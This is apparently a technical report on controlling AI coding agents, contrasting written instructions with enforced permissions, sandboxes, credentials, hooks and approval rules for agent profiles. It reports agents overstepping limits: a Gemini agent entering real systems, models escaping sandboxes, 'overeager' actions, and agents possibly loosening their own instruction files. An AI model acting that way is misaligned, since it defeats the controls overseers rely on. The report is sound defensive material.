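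### Why ETH Zurich found instructions "well followed"

Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear gain in completed tasks in their ETH Zurich study, but they described the instructions in context files as "well followed". That description mostly addresses a different question from the compliance rates of 60% and 17%, so it contradicts them less than it seems to.

Researchers measured whether mentioning a tool made agents use it more, and for the package installer uv it clearly did. This is good evidence of influence, but the average number of uses per task isn't enough to measure compliance. That also requires knowing how many tasks the agent used uv in at all, and whether it also used pip in some of them.

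In the marker experiment, adding the rule raised the share of marked functions from zero to 67.7%. That is a very large effect, and one could fairly say that agents follow the file. But the agent still left about a third of the functions unmarked, which would be a failure for anyone who needed the marker on every function.

The kind of instruction probably matters too. An agent that ignores a command for installing packages may fail at the next step, but it can leave out a marker comment or a disclosure and still finish the task. This would explain why agents so readily use the tools named in their instructions, although no study has compared the two kinds of instruction with the same agents on the same tasks.

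A rules file can serve as a control only if agents follow it every time. For a preference about package installers or comment style, a line that moves an agent from almost never complying to complying most of the time is worth adding. For a rule such as "never remove a column without asking", the team needs a check outside the model to cover the sessions in which the agent doesn't comply.

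## What an agent is told and what it is able to do

GitHub's reference page for agent profiles includes a sample called "test-specialist". According to its description, the agent works on tests "without modifying production code", the code that runs for real users. The instructions are less strict and tell the agent to avoid production code "unless specifically requested". The profile has no `tools` field, so the agent gets every available tool. It can edit any file in the repository and run any command its environment allows.

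The line about production code is an instruction. The model will often follow it, but nothing stops the agent when it doesn't. A permission is a limit that software enforces, whatever the model outputs. An agent that can't write to files can't change production code, even if the model outputs a command to do so.

An instruction influences which tool call the model produces, and a permission applies after the harness receives the call. Scott Logic's *choosing the right tool safety approach for coding agents* (2026) points out that without a check at that stage, the harness runs any call it receives, with the parameters given.

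In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026), Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix sells monitoring software, describes a Gemini agent that was supposed to stay inside a controlled cybersecurity test. A configuration error gave it internet access, and it entered three real systems before it stopped. Assaraf argues that, regardless of its instructions, the agent needed an isolated network, a list of permitted targets, narrower credentials and an independent check before each action.

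### Narrowing the test specialist

A team that wants the sample's description to be reliably true can add a `tools` field and shorten it step by step.

| `tools` field | Can the agent still change production code? | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Yes, with the edit tool or the shell, or through another agent | Nothing |
| `read`, `search`, `edit`, `execute` | Yes, with the edit tool or the shell | Pass work to another custom agent; use tools from MCP servers |
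| `read`, `search`, `edit` | Yes, with the edit tool | Run the tests |
| `read`, `search` | No | Write or run tests |

The first cut takes little away from the specialist and closes an indirect route, since it could otherwise hand a production change to another agent. Removing `execute` takes away much more, because the specialist then has to submit tests it has never run. On GitHub, that entry grants a whole command shell, and the field offers no way to allow only the test command. In the last version, the specialist can only read the code and report which tests are missing.

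Keeping `execute` and dropping `edit` may look like a reasonable compromise, but an agent with a shell can change files through commands.

The tools list can't restrict an agent to editing test files, because it specifies tools and not the files they may touch. Claude Code's permission rules can specify both. *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a vendor's guide, gives the example `Edit(/tests/**)`, which covers edits to files in the project's `tests` folder. Putting that rule on the "allow" list lets the agent edit those files without asking, but the agent can still edit other files if the developer approves.

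The team therefore also needs a "deny" rule for production code, such as `Edit(/src/**)`. It can't deny all edits and then allow edits to tests, because a deny rule overrides an allow rule. So it has to list the production folders, and a new folder has no protection until someone adds it to the list.

A rule in the project's shared settings that denies edits to `src` would also stop the agents that are supposed to fix bugs there. Claude Code can attach a hook to a single subagent, so the limit is better placed in the testing specialist's own file. The hook's script would check the path before each edit and refuse any outside the test folders.

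A hook that examines only the edit tool would still miss a change made through the shell. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, a developer describes how a missed file edit led them to test which tools a guardrail covers and to check the changes on disk.

The most dependable way to check this agent is to look at which files changed during the task. A script can list them and fail if any is outside the test folders, whichever tool made the change. The same script can run on a Copilot pull request as an automated workflow. It wouldn't prevent the agent from changing production code in its temporary environment, but it could keep the change out of the shared version. A person could override the check when someone had asked for a production change, an exception that can't be written into a tool list.

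### Who sets each limit, and who can loosen it

Agents that run commands, use the network and log in to other services need more than a check on changed files. The main kinds of limit on these agents differ in who controls them, and some are files in the repository.

| Limit | Who usually sets it | Can a repository file loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The author of the agent profile | Yes, if the list is in that file |
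| Path and command rules | The project, a developer or an administrator | Partly: it can add "allow" rules, but these don't override a "deny" rule |
| Approval prompts | The developer, by choosing a mode | Partly: "allow" rules remove prompts unless an administrator has blocked such rules |
| Sandbox | The harness's defaults, a developer or an administrator | Sometimes: a Codex profile can choose its own sandbox mode |
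| Network limits | Whoever runs the agent's environment | Yes, if the configuration is in the repository |
| Credentials | Administrators of the service or secret store | No, but a profile can use secrets that administrators have made available to agents |
| Hooks | The project, a developer or an administrator | Yes, if the hook is in the repository |
| Administrator settings | The platform team | No |

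GitHub's order of precedence makes tool lists especially easy to loosen. An organisation can define agents for all its repositories, but if a repository defines an agent with the same name, GitHub uses the repository's version. A repository could therefore override the organisation's read-only security reviewer with one that has every tool.

GitHub's defaults limit even an agent with no tool list. As of June 2026, every tool in Copilot cloud agent's built-in GitHub server is read-only, and the server's token (a temporary credential) covers only the source repository. The agent's browser server can reach only the machine the agent runs on.

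### Rules for files and commands

Teams can commit Claude Code's permission rules to the repository, and individual developers can add their own, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains. Anthropic's sample settings file lets the agent run the project's tests and its lint command (a check for style and common errors) without asking. The file blocks it from running `curl` and from reading the `.env` file and the `secrets` folder, where projects often keep passwords.

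Deny rules take precedence over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, according to eesel AI's *Claude Code admin controls*. A project file therefore can't cancel an administrator's deny rule by allowing the same command. But a deny list blocks only what is on it, so an agent that is denied `curl` may still be able to use the network through another program.

Barbaste and colleagues describe Codex as having the most elaborate safety design of the eleven harnesses they studied, because it combines its own policy rules with a model that reviews requests for approval and a sandbox for three operating systems. They also compared versions from April and July 2026 and found that policies about behaviour were moving from the prompt's prose into configuration. If that continues, teams will depend less on how they word a rule.

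### Sandboxes, networks and credentials

Claude Code's sandbox uses controls built into the operating system. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent can by default read files, but it can write only inside its workspace and cannot make network connections. Protecting a file of passwords elsewhere on the machine therefore still requires a deny rule. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply it, so a developer who approves a request carelessly can let a command run without the sandbox.

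A virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, gives stronger isolation. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The machine can access only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's credentials stay outside it. But the isolation also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor their employees' computers. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, but concedes that these don't replace live monitoring.

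*Blast Radius Is the Permission Model* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends blocking all outgoing network connections except the few the task needs, such as those to the server that supplies software packages. The post, from a personal blog, reports that Copilot's agent has such a firewall on by default. It also relays advice from the chipmaker NVIDIA that neither users nor agents should be able to override the blocks, because an agent that can edit its own network settings can remove its own restrictions.

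Even a short list of allowed addresses may permit more than its author intended. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher showed that files could leave Claude Cowork through an address on the approved list. It now treats each approved address as permission to use everything the service at that address can do.

Credentials determine what an agent can do once it has reached a service. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, rules out lending an agent a developer's login, because the agent would have all of that developer's access and the logs would not show whether the agent or the developer had acted. He would give every agent its own identity. If an agent works for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both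 it and the person are allowed to do.

Thakker also advises against giving an agent any long-lived secret. A short-lived credential limits how long a leak is useful. A proxy, a program between the agent and the service, can add the credential to each request so that the agent never sees it. Neither measure prevents an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. A proxy that adds credentials to any request the agent makes can make matters worse, so it needs its own list of permitted destinations.

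The service that accepts a credential determines what it permits, so a repository file can't expand those permissions. An agent whose token only permits reading a database can't delete a column, however badly its profile is worded.

### Hooks and administrator settings

*Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex Hooks Explained* (van der Lee, 2026) shows, with an example that builds an app, that all three tools support hooks. Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex adopted Claude Code's hook names word for word, which should make it easier to move a hook between the two.

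A hook in a repository is also code that comes with someone else's project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of weaknesses that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for that agreement before it reads or runs the project's configuration. This protects developers who decline, but those who accept get the project's hooks, whether the hooks restrict the agent or do something harmful.

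Limits that must hold in every repository belong in settings that a repository can't change. For Claude Code, administrators put these in `managed-settings.json`. Anthropic's sample file stops Claude Code from reading two sets of secret files and makes it ignore permission rules from users and projects. It also turns off the mode that skips approval prompts. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. The equivalent file for Codex is `requirements.toml`, according to PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*.

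An administrator still has to make sure these settings take effect. eesel AI warns that a policy set in Anthropic's web console may not reach a developer who uses Claude through another company's servers. If an organisation has several sources of managed settings, Claude Code by default generally applies only the highest-ranked one. Anthropic notes that a cloud session reads only some of the settings files that apply on a developer's machine. Developers can run `/status` to see which source loaded, and a platform team should try a forbidden action in each environment its agents use.

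### Approving each action or setting limits in advance

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required the user's approval for every write, command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic concludes that people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

That is plausible, but the 93% doesn't prove it. If nearly all the requests were harmless, a careful developer would also approve nearly all of them. The overall approval rate doesn't show how many of the harmful requests users approved, which is what matters.

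The sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. A developer who used to see 50 a day would see about eight and could give each one more thought. This figure doesn't measure whether there were fewer accidents. The reason to think the sandbox is safer is that its limit on writing outside the workspace applies equally to every command, no matter how many came before.

Anthropic has also automated some approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, software lets safer actions through and catches about 83% of "overeager" ones before they run. It may be more consistent than a tired person, but it still misses about one in six overeager actions, so it does not set a firm limit on what the agent can do.

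Limits set in advance also help when the user makes the mistake. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a harmful task that looked routine. Claude completed it in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the task.

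Approvals remain useful for decisions that depend on circumstances. A permission can block all column deletions, but it can't determine whether a particular column is safe to delete today. Assaraf suggests letting an agent read from a production database without approval, requiring approval for some writes and blocking destructive actions. Thoughtworks' *Engineering the harness* keeps human confirmation for choices that are hard to reverse or affect many systems, such as changes to a database's structure. Confirming such choices seems the best use of a developer's attention, provided the prompt shows the consequences as well as the command.

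### The case for wide permissions

Narrow permissions can keep an agent from doing its job. A test specialist without a shell can't run its tests, and an agent that stops for approval every few minutes can't finish a long job while its developer is in a meeting. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* reports that many developers have their agents accept every action automatically, which lets an agent do anything the developer can do. These developers probably get some benefit from this.

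Anthropic makes the same argument about its own staff. Some of them now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. It says this makes them more productive, and argues that as agents take on more of the work, a company also loses out by not using them. Anthropic sells Claude and reports no measurement of the gain, but its willingness to accept the risk itself is some evidence for its claim.

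Lecture slides from UT Austin show how one experienced user justifies loose settings. The instructor's configuration lets the agent run any shell command without asking, except for about 20 that are blocked because they could cause familiar disasters. The instructor has committed and pushed everything important, so a copy exists elsewhere, and reads the changes before accepting them. In the slides, the instructor advises students not to start this way, because the protection comes from these habits rather than the configuration.

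Those habits work well for damage to code, which Git can usually undo. They don't cover effects outside the repository, such as a deleted customer record or a password sent to a stranger. A platform team also can't assume that 200 developers all have the instructor's habits.

Broad permissions are easiest to justify when an agent runs in a restricted environment. Anthropic publishes a container, an isolated workspace for running software, in which Claude Code can work unattended without approval for each action. An agent there could have a full shell and every development tool, but no production credentials and few places to send data. A team can often freely grant the tools that account for most of the agent's speed while strictly limiting credentials and network access, which account for most of the serious risk.

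The agent's environment has to be secure. Anthropic has seen its models get out of a sandbox to complete a task, and it warns that more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

### Turning written rules into checks

Many rules in an AGENTS.md file are too specific for a sandbox or a credential to enforce. A team can write its own checks for them, but a long file may need dozens. *ContextCov* (Reshabh Sharma, 2026) describes a University of Washington tool that generates the checks from the file.

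ContextCov first splits the file into separate rules. It keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't also apply to the front end. Models then rewrite each rule as a complete statement and write a check for it. A rule about commands becomes a check that can block a command before it runs. Rules about coding style become searches of the code's structure, and rules about which parts of a project may use which others become checks on the links between files. If a rule requires judgement, a model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

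The agent instructions for Microsoft's VS Code forbid the command `npm run compile`. If an agent tries to run it, ContextCov blocks the command, displays the rule and tells the agent to check the build output instead.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, using the OpenCode harness with GPT-5.2. The agent had an AGENTS.md file in its prompt in all three conditions. In the first, it received no feedback. In the second, another model compared the agent's work with the file and sent back comments. In the third, ContextCov's checks reported violations to the agent. With either kind of feedback, the agent could make up to five rounds of corrections.

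| Condition | Final changes with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| AGENTS.md and comments from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| AGENTS.md and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The results in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because the same checks that gave the agent feedback also decided whether its work was clean. An agent that can keep correcting its work until those checks pass should do well on them. The 88.3% shows that agents respond to specific error messages, but not that they satisfied 88.3% of what the projects' developers wanted.

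The checks also raised some false alarms. They flagged 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code, and people who examined a sample of 384 agreed with about 83%. The projects had no AGENTS.md files, so a model wrote them from existing documentation and settings.

The last column is a fairer comparison because it uses the benchmark's own tests. The gain over AGENTS.md alone is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but Sharma made three comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the agent with only AGENTS.md had no chance to revise its work. The result is therefore weak evidence that checks help an agent solve more tasks, but reasonable evidence that they don't hinder it. However, they made the average run 29% longer.

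ContextCov interprets unclear rules strictly. It turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on competing package installers throughout the project, even if the author meant only one folder. It might well drop the test specialist's "unless specifically requested" for the same reason. Sharma distinguishes the tool from a security sandbox, because it is meant to stop a well-intentioned agent from making mistakes and assumes that nobody is attacking the project.

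### Guidelines and guardrails

In *Guidelines and Guardrails Belong in Git*, Pike (2026) distinguishes guidelines, which steer an agent towards good work, from guardrails, which send it back when it has done something wrong. A team that doesn't want enormous files can set a guideline by asking the agent not to write them, or a guardrail by having a script reject them before they reach the shared repository.

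Pike groups sandboxes with guidelines because both are in place before the work starts, and he counts reviews by people and by models as guardrails. This grouping doesn't match the difference between an instruction and a permission. His second distinction matches it more closely. It separates deterministic measures, which give the same result every time, from those that depend on a model's or a person's judgement. However, a test suite is deterministic and doesn't restrict what the agent does while it works.

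*GenAI-based development platform* (2026) describes a team that uses several of these measures for the same purpose. A skill gives the agent a checklist to follow before it commits a change. A script then runs at each commit, further checks run on GitHub, and an automated review examines the pull request. Only the checklist depends on the agent following it, so the later stages can still catch problems if the agent skips it.

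Not every rule needs this treatment. *From prompt rules to failing tests* set out to show that agents ignore written rules, but found that current models follow clearly stated ones well. The previous generation of models almost never followed the same instructions, and sessions that broke a rule still passed every functional test and produced clean summaries. The paper recommends starting with a written rule and adding a check where the team needs to know whether the agent followed it. Given how widely measured compliance rates vary, this is sensible for conventions but too relaxed for anything that could destroy data, because the first violation may do the damage.

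A check also enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Pike describes projects that told agents to begin every fix with a failing test and ended up with thousands of useless tests. Agents that sometimes ignored the instruction would have done less damage. A team should therefore watch what happens when agents follow a rule before making it compulsory.

### The least access for four workflow agents

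GitHub's sample agents handle security audits, infrastructure compliance, release notes and incident response, so a single set of permissions would give most of them more access than they need. For infrastructure, Thakker advises separating permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. An agent can prepare a change and preview its effects, but the change is applied only through the same review and pipeline as a person's work. The compliance agent needs even less access because it only comments on changes that others propose.

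The same reasoning applies to all four, as the table shows. GitHub's tool list is too coarse to set some limits, such as restricting the release notes agent to editing a single file. Those limits have to come from a sandbox, a credential or a check on the changed files.

| Agent | Access it needs | Access to withhold | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Read the named repositories; run scanners in a sandbox; connect only to the servers that update the scanners | Changing code; production credentials | Which findings to fix first |
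| Infrastructure compliance | Read the proposed change and the team's policies | A shell; the network; credentials that can apply changes | Whether to approve the change |
| Release notes | Read merged pull requests; edit `CHANGELOG.md`, with a check that no other file has changed | A shell; edits to any other file | Whether the notes are ready to publish |
| Incident response | Read logs, error rates and recent releases for the affected service, with a short-lived credential; connect only to the monitoring systems | Changing code; restarting the service; reversing a release | Any action on the live service |

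## Who may change an agent's definition

Suppose a company has a security reviewer agent that all its teams use. Its profile lets it read and search code but not change it, and tells it to report any database query built from text a user typed. The agent keeps reporting such queries in test code, where they are usually harmless, so an engineer adds one line to the profile: "Ignore files in the `tests` folder." The pull request shows one new sentence in a Markdown file, and a colleague approves it in a few seconds.

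Every later task that uses the new version skips that folder, where one team keeps a script that cleans up a live customer database. No test fails and no error appears. The only effect is that nobody receives a warning the agent would otherwise have given.

### Documentation, code or access rights

The argument for reviewing an edit to an agent's definition as documentation is that it is faster. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 context files in public repositories and found that developers revise them in small steps, typically one to three days apart. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words. If each of these edits had to wait for a security engineer, many people would leave wrong instructions in place. But of the 100 commits the researchers read that were made after a file's creation, 92 added, changed or removed an instruction. The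 other eight were pure maintenance, such as reformatting, so calling these edits documentation makes most of them sound more harmless than they are.

The edit also resembles a code change, because it alters what a program does for everyone and the team can test and undo it. But reading the edit is a weaker check than reading a code change. Tsuchida and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 followed one wording of a rule in 72% of sessions and another wording in 17%, a difference no reviewer could have predicted from the text. A team that reviews profiles as code therefore has to run them as well as read them.

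Editing the settings at the top of the file can change an agent's access rights. Adding `execute` to the security reviewer's tool list, for example, would give it a command shell in every repository that uses it. Companies don't normally let employees approve their own access, and the same principle applies to changes to these settings. It is harder to justify applying it to the written instructions, since they can't give an agent a tool it lacks. The security reviewer is an exception because other people rely on its warnings, so telling it to skip a folder weakens a security control.

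A sensible policy would use all three standards. Anyone on the team could fix a spelling mistake, and the profile's owner would approve a changed instruction after a trial. A change to tools, MCP servers or hooks would also need approval from whoever grants access, and the security team would approve every change to its reviewer's instructions. Code-owner rules apply to whole files, so they can't single out changes to these settings. A team could write a script that compares the settings in the old and new versions and requires a second approval when they differ.

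### Which profile wins

On GitHub, an enterprise, an organisation within it and a single repository can each define custom agents. If profiles at different levels have the same file name, the repository's overrides the organisation's, which overrides the enterprise's.

If the company's profile is `security-reviewer.md`, the mobile team can replace it in its own repository by adding a file with the same name. The team might do this without knowing that the company has such an agent. Developers who select the security reviewer there will get the mobile team's version. If the security team later adds a check for a new kind of flaw to the company's profile, that check won't reach the mobile team's repository.

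The rule makes sense for an agent that writes tests, because the people who maintain the code know best how to test it. It is a poor fit for a company-wide control, because anyone who can merge a file into a repository can replace the control in that repository.

Claude Code has the opposite rule. As of November 2026, subagents that an organisation's administrators deploy take precedence over project and personal ones with the same name, according to Anthropic. The mobile team would have to give its version another name, and the company's reviewer would remain available under the original one. This rule is the better default for a security control, but it is less convenient for a team with good reason to adapt a shared agent.

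Ideally, the author of a profile could decide whether lower levels may override it. GitHub offers that choice for some administrator settings, but its profile format has no field for it.

### What administrators can lock

GitHub's administrators can't currently solve the name problem with a setting. As of 24 November 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* lists 20 settings, and none of them controls profile names or precedence. Administrators can still limit agents, regardless of which profile they use, by blocking particular commands, files and web addresses, requiring a sandbox, and disabling the mode that skips approval prompts. According to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*, no organisation within the enterprise can override these settings.

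The lists of allowed and blocked MCP servers don't apply to servers defined in a repository's agent profile, so a profile can still introduce a server that the company has banned. GitHub suggests using the agent's firewall to block the addresses such a server needs to start. Cloud sessions can run in GitHub's sandboxes or on GitHub Actions, its automation service, and the two support different settings. Tasks assigned through an issue can run only on Actions, so testing a limit in a code editor doesn't show that it applies to those tasks.

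These controls are also changing quickly. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) listed five settings on 1 July. In August, GitHub (2026) let administrators mark individual settings as overridable by particular teams, giving the example of a team of AI "pioneers" that could skip approval prompts. By November, according to the reference page, no team could restore the mode that skips these prompts once any level had disabled it, so a policy written in August could be wrong.

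GitHub's *Preparing to use custom agents in your enterprise* describes how administrators can let only enterprise owners edit agent profile files by using a ruleset, a set of conditions on changes to a repository. Other people with write access can still propose changes in a pull request. As a side effect, the ruleset stops organisation owners from creating or editing their own organisation's agents, unless someone narrows it.

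The ruleset may also cover profiles in ordinary repositories. According to GitHub, the default version protects two folders, `agents` and `.github/agents`, and ordinary repositories keep their profiles in the second. An administrator can check by trying to add a profile to one of these repositories. If the ruleset blocks the attempt, the mobile team can't accidentally replace the security reviewer, but it also can't create a harmless agent for release notes without help from an enterprise owner.

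That would be too strict in a large company. A required check could instead reject pull requests that add a profile with a reserved name, such as `security-reviewer`. It would not cover unmerged branches, so an essential security check should not depend on which profile a developer selects.

### Instructions that outlive the code

Strict approval rules also have a drawback, because an instruction can become wrong when nobody edits it. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. In one, the file specified `print` for progress messages, although the code now used a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

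The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu repeated the runs with one extra sentence, which told the agent to follow the existing code where it conflicted with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. No agent rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

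They attribute the agents' original behaviour to how each source reaches the model. The harness delivers the file as an instruction, but the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text planted in a web page can't redirect the models. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the extra sentence specified which source to prefer, and an agent might have obeyed it whatever had caused the original behaviour.

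The sentence would also be harmful in some projects. In all 40 cases the file was outdated, but when a team has just decided to switch from `print` to logging, the file is current and most of the code is old. An agent given the sentence would probably keep writing `print`. Such migrations are common in large codebases, and Xu and Wu did not test one, so a team should be careful about adopting the sentence everywhere.

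Approval rules for a shared file don't cover everything an agent reads. The researchers put the sentence in the developer's personal instruction file, which colleagues don't review, and that one line reversed most of the project's written conventions.

Real outdated instructions can be harder to notice. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three such instructions from active projects. The AGENTS.md file of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, gave a test command for a folder that had moved in July 2026. The researchers planted bugs and asked two Claude models to fix them, giving the models the old command, a corrected one or none.

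With the outdated command, agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs but still fixed the bug in 79. However, in 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, its first check after the repair ran no tests, yet the harness recorded the command as successful. Someone reviewing only the finished code would not have noticed this. Sonnet also needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command, although the researchers call that comparison exploratory.

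Across all three projects, agents used an outdated path in 133 runs and identified it in their final report in only 21. None suggested correcting the instruction, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the study's 732 runs. Leaving the files unchanged was not disobedience, since the task was to fix a bug, but a team can't expect agents to maintain their instructions unless someone asks them to.

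### How well people maintain the files

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had changed between 59% and 67% of context files in more than one commit, depending on the tool. Of the 100 commits the researchers read, 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any.

Xu and Wu cite a much less encouraging figure. In 441 company repositories, developers had never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after committing them. Differences between the samples could explain much of the gap. *Agent READMEs* selected public projects in which coding agents were already contributing, and those teams have more reason to revise their files.

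Frequent editing doesn't reliably remove outdated instructions. The three that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied had survived 2, 4 and 13 later edits to their files. People who add a line to a file evidently don't reread the rest. A better time to check is when the code changes. For example, someone who moves a folder could search the instruction files for the old path as part of the same pull request.

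### Agents as authors

Agents already write some of the edits to instruction files. Sharma counted 2,573 commits to these files among the 52 leading projects with an instruction file. Of these, 393 (15.3%) were openly AI-written, meaning that an agent's account made the commit or the commit message named an AI as co-author. One project, garrytan/gstack, accounted for 101 of the 393. Excluding that project, the share rose from 6% in the last quarter of 2025 to 22% between 1 October and 27 November 2026.

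These shares are lower bounds on AI involvement, because many people don't declare it. They don't measure how often agents change their instructions unsupervised, since a developer may have dictated the new rule and read the result before committing it. The counts also cover context files in very popular projects, so they may not apply to agent profiles inside companies.

Letting an agent suggest changes to its own instructions can be useful. For example, an agent that has just discovered that a test folder moved can suggest the new path. But it may also turn a mistaken guess into a permanent rule, or remove a restriction that made its task harder. The human reviewer may miss this if the edit is one line in a pull request with 400 lines of code. A team could require agents to propose such edits in a separate pull request, so that someone reviews them on their own.

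That review may come too late to protect the session in which the agent made the edit, because Claude Code starts using a changed subagent file almost at once. The harness therefore needs its own protection.

Claude Code treats the `.claude` folder as a protected path. Anthropic says Claude Code never automatically approves writes to protected paths, except in the mode that skips all prompts and in some planning sessions. But Anthropic encourages users to have Claude write subagent files, so a team should test whether the protection covers `.claude/agents`. According to OpenAI, Codex's default sandbox makes the `.git` and `.agents` folders read-only. That rule doesn't cover an AGENTS.md file at the project's root, which is outside both folders.

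Copilot administrators can require a new approval each time an agent edits files in a chosen path. An earlier approval doesn't satisfy this requirement, and neither does the mode that skips prompts. GitHub's example covers a source folder, but a rule such as `Edit(/.github/agents/**)` should also require approval for edits to agent profiles in products that support it.

### Required approval and central catalogues

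A repository lists its code owners in a file named CODEOWNERS. For agent definitions, the file should cover the profile folders of every tool the team uses, the context files, and any settings or hooks. It should also cover CODEOWNERS itself. Otherwise, a pull request could change who has to approve the next one.

The owner should usually be someone who works with the agent. A central group that approves every edit in 300 repositories would become a bottleneck, and its members wouldn't know about local changes such as a moved test folder. The group would do better to review shared profiles and settings that expand access.

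Shared profiles can live in a central repository named `.github-private`, where GitHub supports both code owners and rulesets. If the company lets all employees read it, any of them can propose a correction, though few can approve one. This seems right for the security reviewer, because the engineer annoyed by false alarms can still suggest the new line, and someone who knows about the database script has a chance to object.

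Organisations also need to maintain the list of people with approval rights. GitHub warns that policies can drift when too many people can change them, and advises companies to review that access regularly and monitor the audit log.

A company can also distribute agents in plugins, which are packages of extensions that users install from a catalogue called a marketplace. GitHub's *About enterprise-managed plugin standards* describes a preview feature that lets administrators choose which marketplaces are available and which plugins install automatically. In Claude Code, the name of each agent from a plugin includes the plugin's name, which avoids accidental clashes with a project's agents.

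For security, Claude Code ignores three fields in a plugin agent's file: hooks, MCP servers and permission mode. This prevents a plugin from quietly expanding an agent's access, but it can also remove a restriction. For example, a hook in a testing agent's file that blocks edits outside the test folders will stop working when the company distributes the file as a plugin. The author can put the hook in the plugin's configuration, but it will then apply whenever the plugin is enabled, including when the main agent is legitimately editing production code.

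### Trying an edit before it spreads

The first test should check that the file loads. Claude Code's `claude plugin validate` command checks a folder of agents for settings it can't parse, but it doesn't detect a missing name. Claude Code treats a file without a name as documentation and skips it. Misspelled fields appear only in a debug log.

Testing the agent's behaviour takes more work. Mehtiyev and colleagues offer a useful model, because they kept the code and tasks the same and changed only the instruction. For the security reviewer, the team could plant ten known flaws in a copy of a repository, including some in the `tests` folder, and run the old and new profiles five times each. If the new profile reports fewer false alarms but misses the flaw in the database script, the team can see the drawback of the extra line.

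A reviewer should read a few complete transcripts from each version as well as count the flaws found. The pyflow agents fixed almost every bug while using the outdated command, and only their tool calls showed that the test runs were empty.

Ten test runs are reasonable for a change to a shared security agent but excessive for a corrected folder name. They can also miss a rare failure, so a company might release the new profile to one team before the rest. GitHub similarly recommends trying its managed settings on a small group of devices first. In Claude Code, a developer can use the `--agents` option to define a subagent for a single session and try an edit without saving it for anyone else.

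### Retiring instructions and profiles

Correcting an outdated instruction takes longer than deleting it but gives better results. In one of the three projects Mehtiyev and colleagues studied, the instructions pointed to an old code folder. When the researchers removed that reference, agents still guessed the old location in 20 of 80 runs, but when they corrected it, no agent did. For pyflow, Sonnet needed as many tool calls with no test command as with the outdated one. If the folder or command has a replacement, the team should name it. Deletion makes sense when what the instruction describes no longer exists.

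Retiring a whole profile on GitHub also requires checking the other levels. If the mobile team deletes its `security-reviewer.md`, the company's version should take over under the same name because of the precedence rule. If the company retires its version first, the mobile team's copy remains in use, and developers may assume that the security team still maintains it. Pull requests already in progress keep the version they started with.

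Someone has to notice when a profile is no longer useful. GitHub's profile format has a `metadata` field for notes, where a team could record an owner and the next review date. A profile without a willing owner is a good candidate for removal, because nobody will correct it when the code changes.

### Configuration from outside

According to Anthropic, everyone who clones a repository with committed Claude Code settings gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. This is convenient for colleagues, but configuration from untrusted repositories has been a security problem, so vendors added prompts for developers to confirm whether they trust a project.

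Claude Code saves a developer's decision to trust each project, so she is also trusting whoever reviews later changes to the project's files. Requiring code owners to approve changes to agent definitions therefore protects an open-source project's users as well as its maintainers.

A trust prompt gives little protection when someone copies a profile from a public collection into a repository the team already trusts. GitHub's reference page links to one such community collection. The team should review a copied profile as it would code from a stranger, starting with the tool list and other settings.

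## Reviewing what agents change in shared code

An agent with a carefully maintained profile can still make a bad change. Many developers would say code review exists to catch such changes, and most teams already review each other's work. Having a person read every pull request before merging it makes the agent's setup matter much less, provided that the pull request shows everything the agent did and the reviewer has the time and ability to judge it.

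### Actions that come before the review

Suppose a developer asks a database agent to find out why a report is slow. The agent connects to a test database that several teams share, deletes a large table to try a different layout, and then improves the report's query. Its pull request changes two lines, and a reviewer who rejects them does not restore the table.

An agent's edit to the code doesn't affect colleagues until someone merges it, but when the agent runs a command or calls an outside service, the effect is immediate. Some agents, such as GitHub's sample agent for incident response, can finish a job without opening a pull request.

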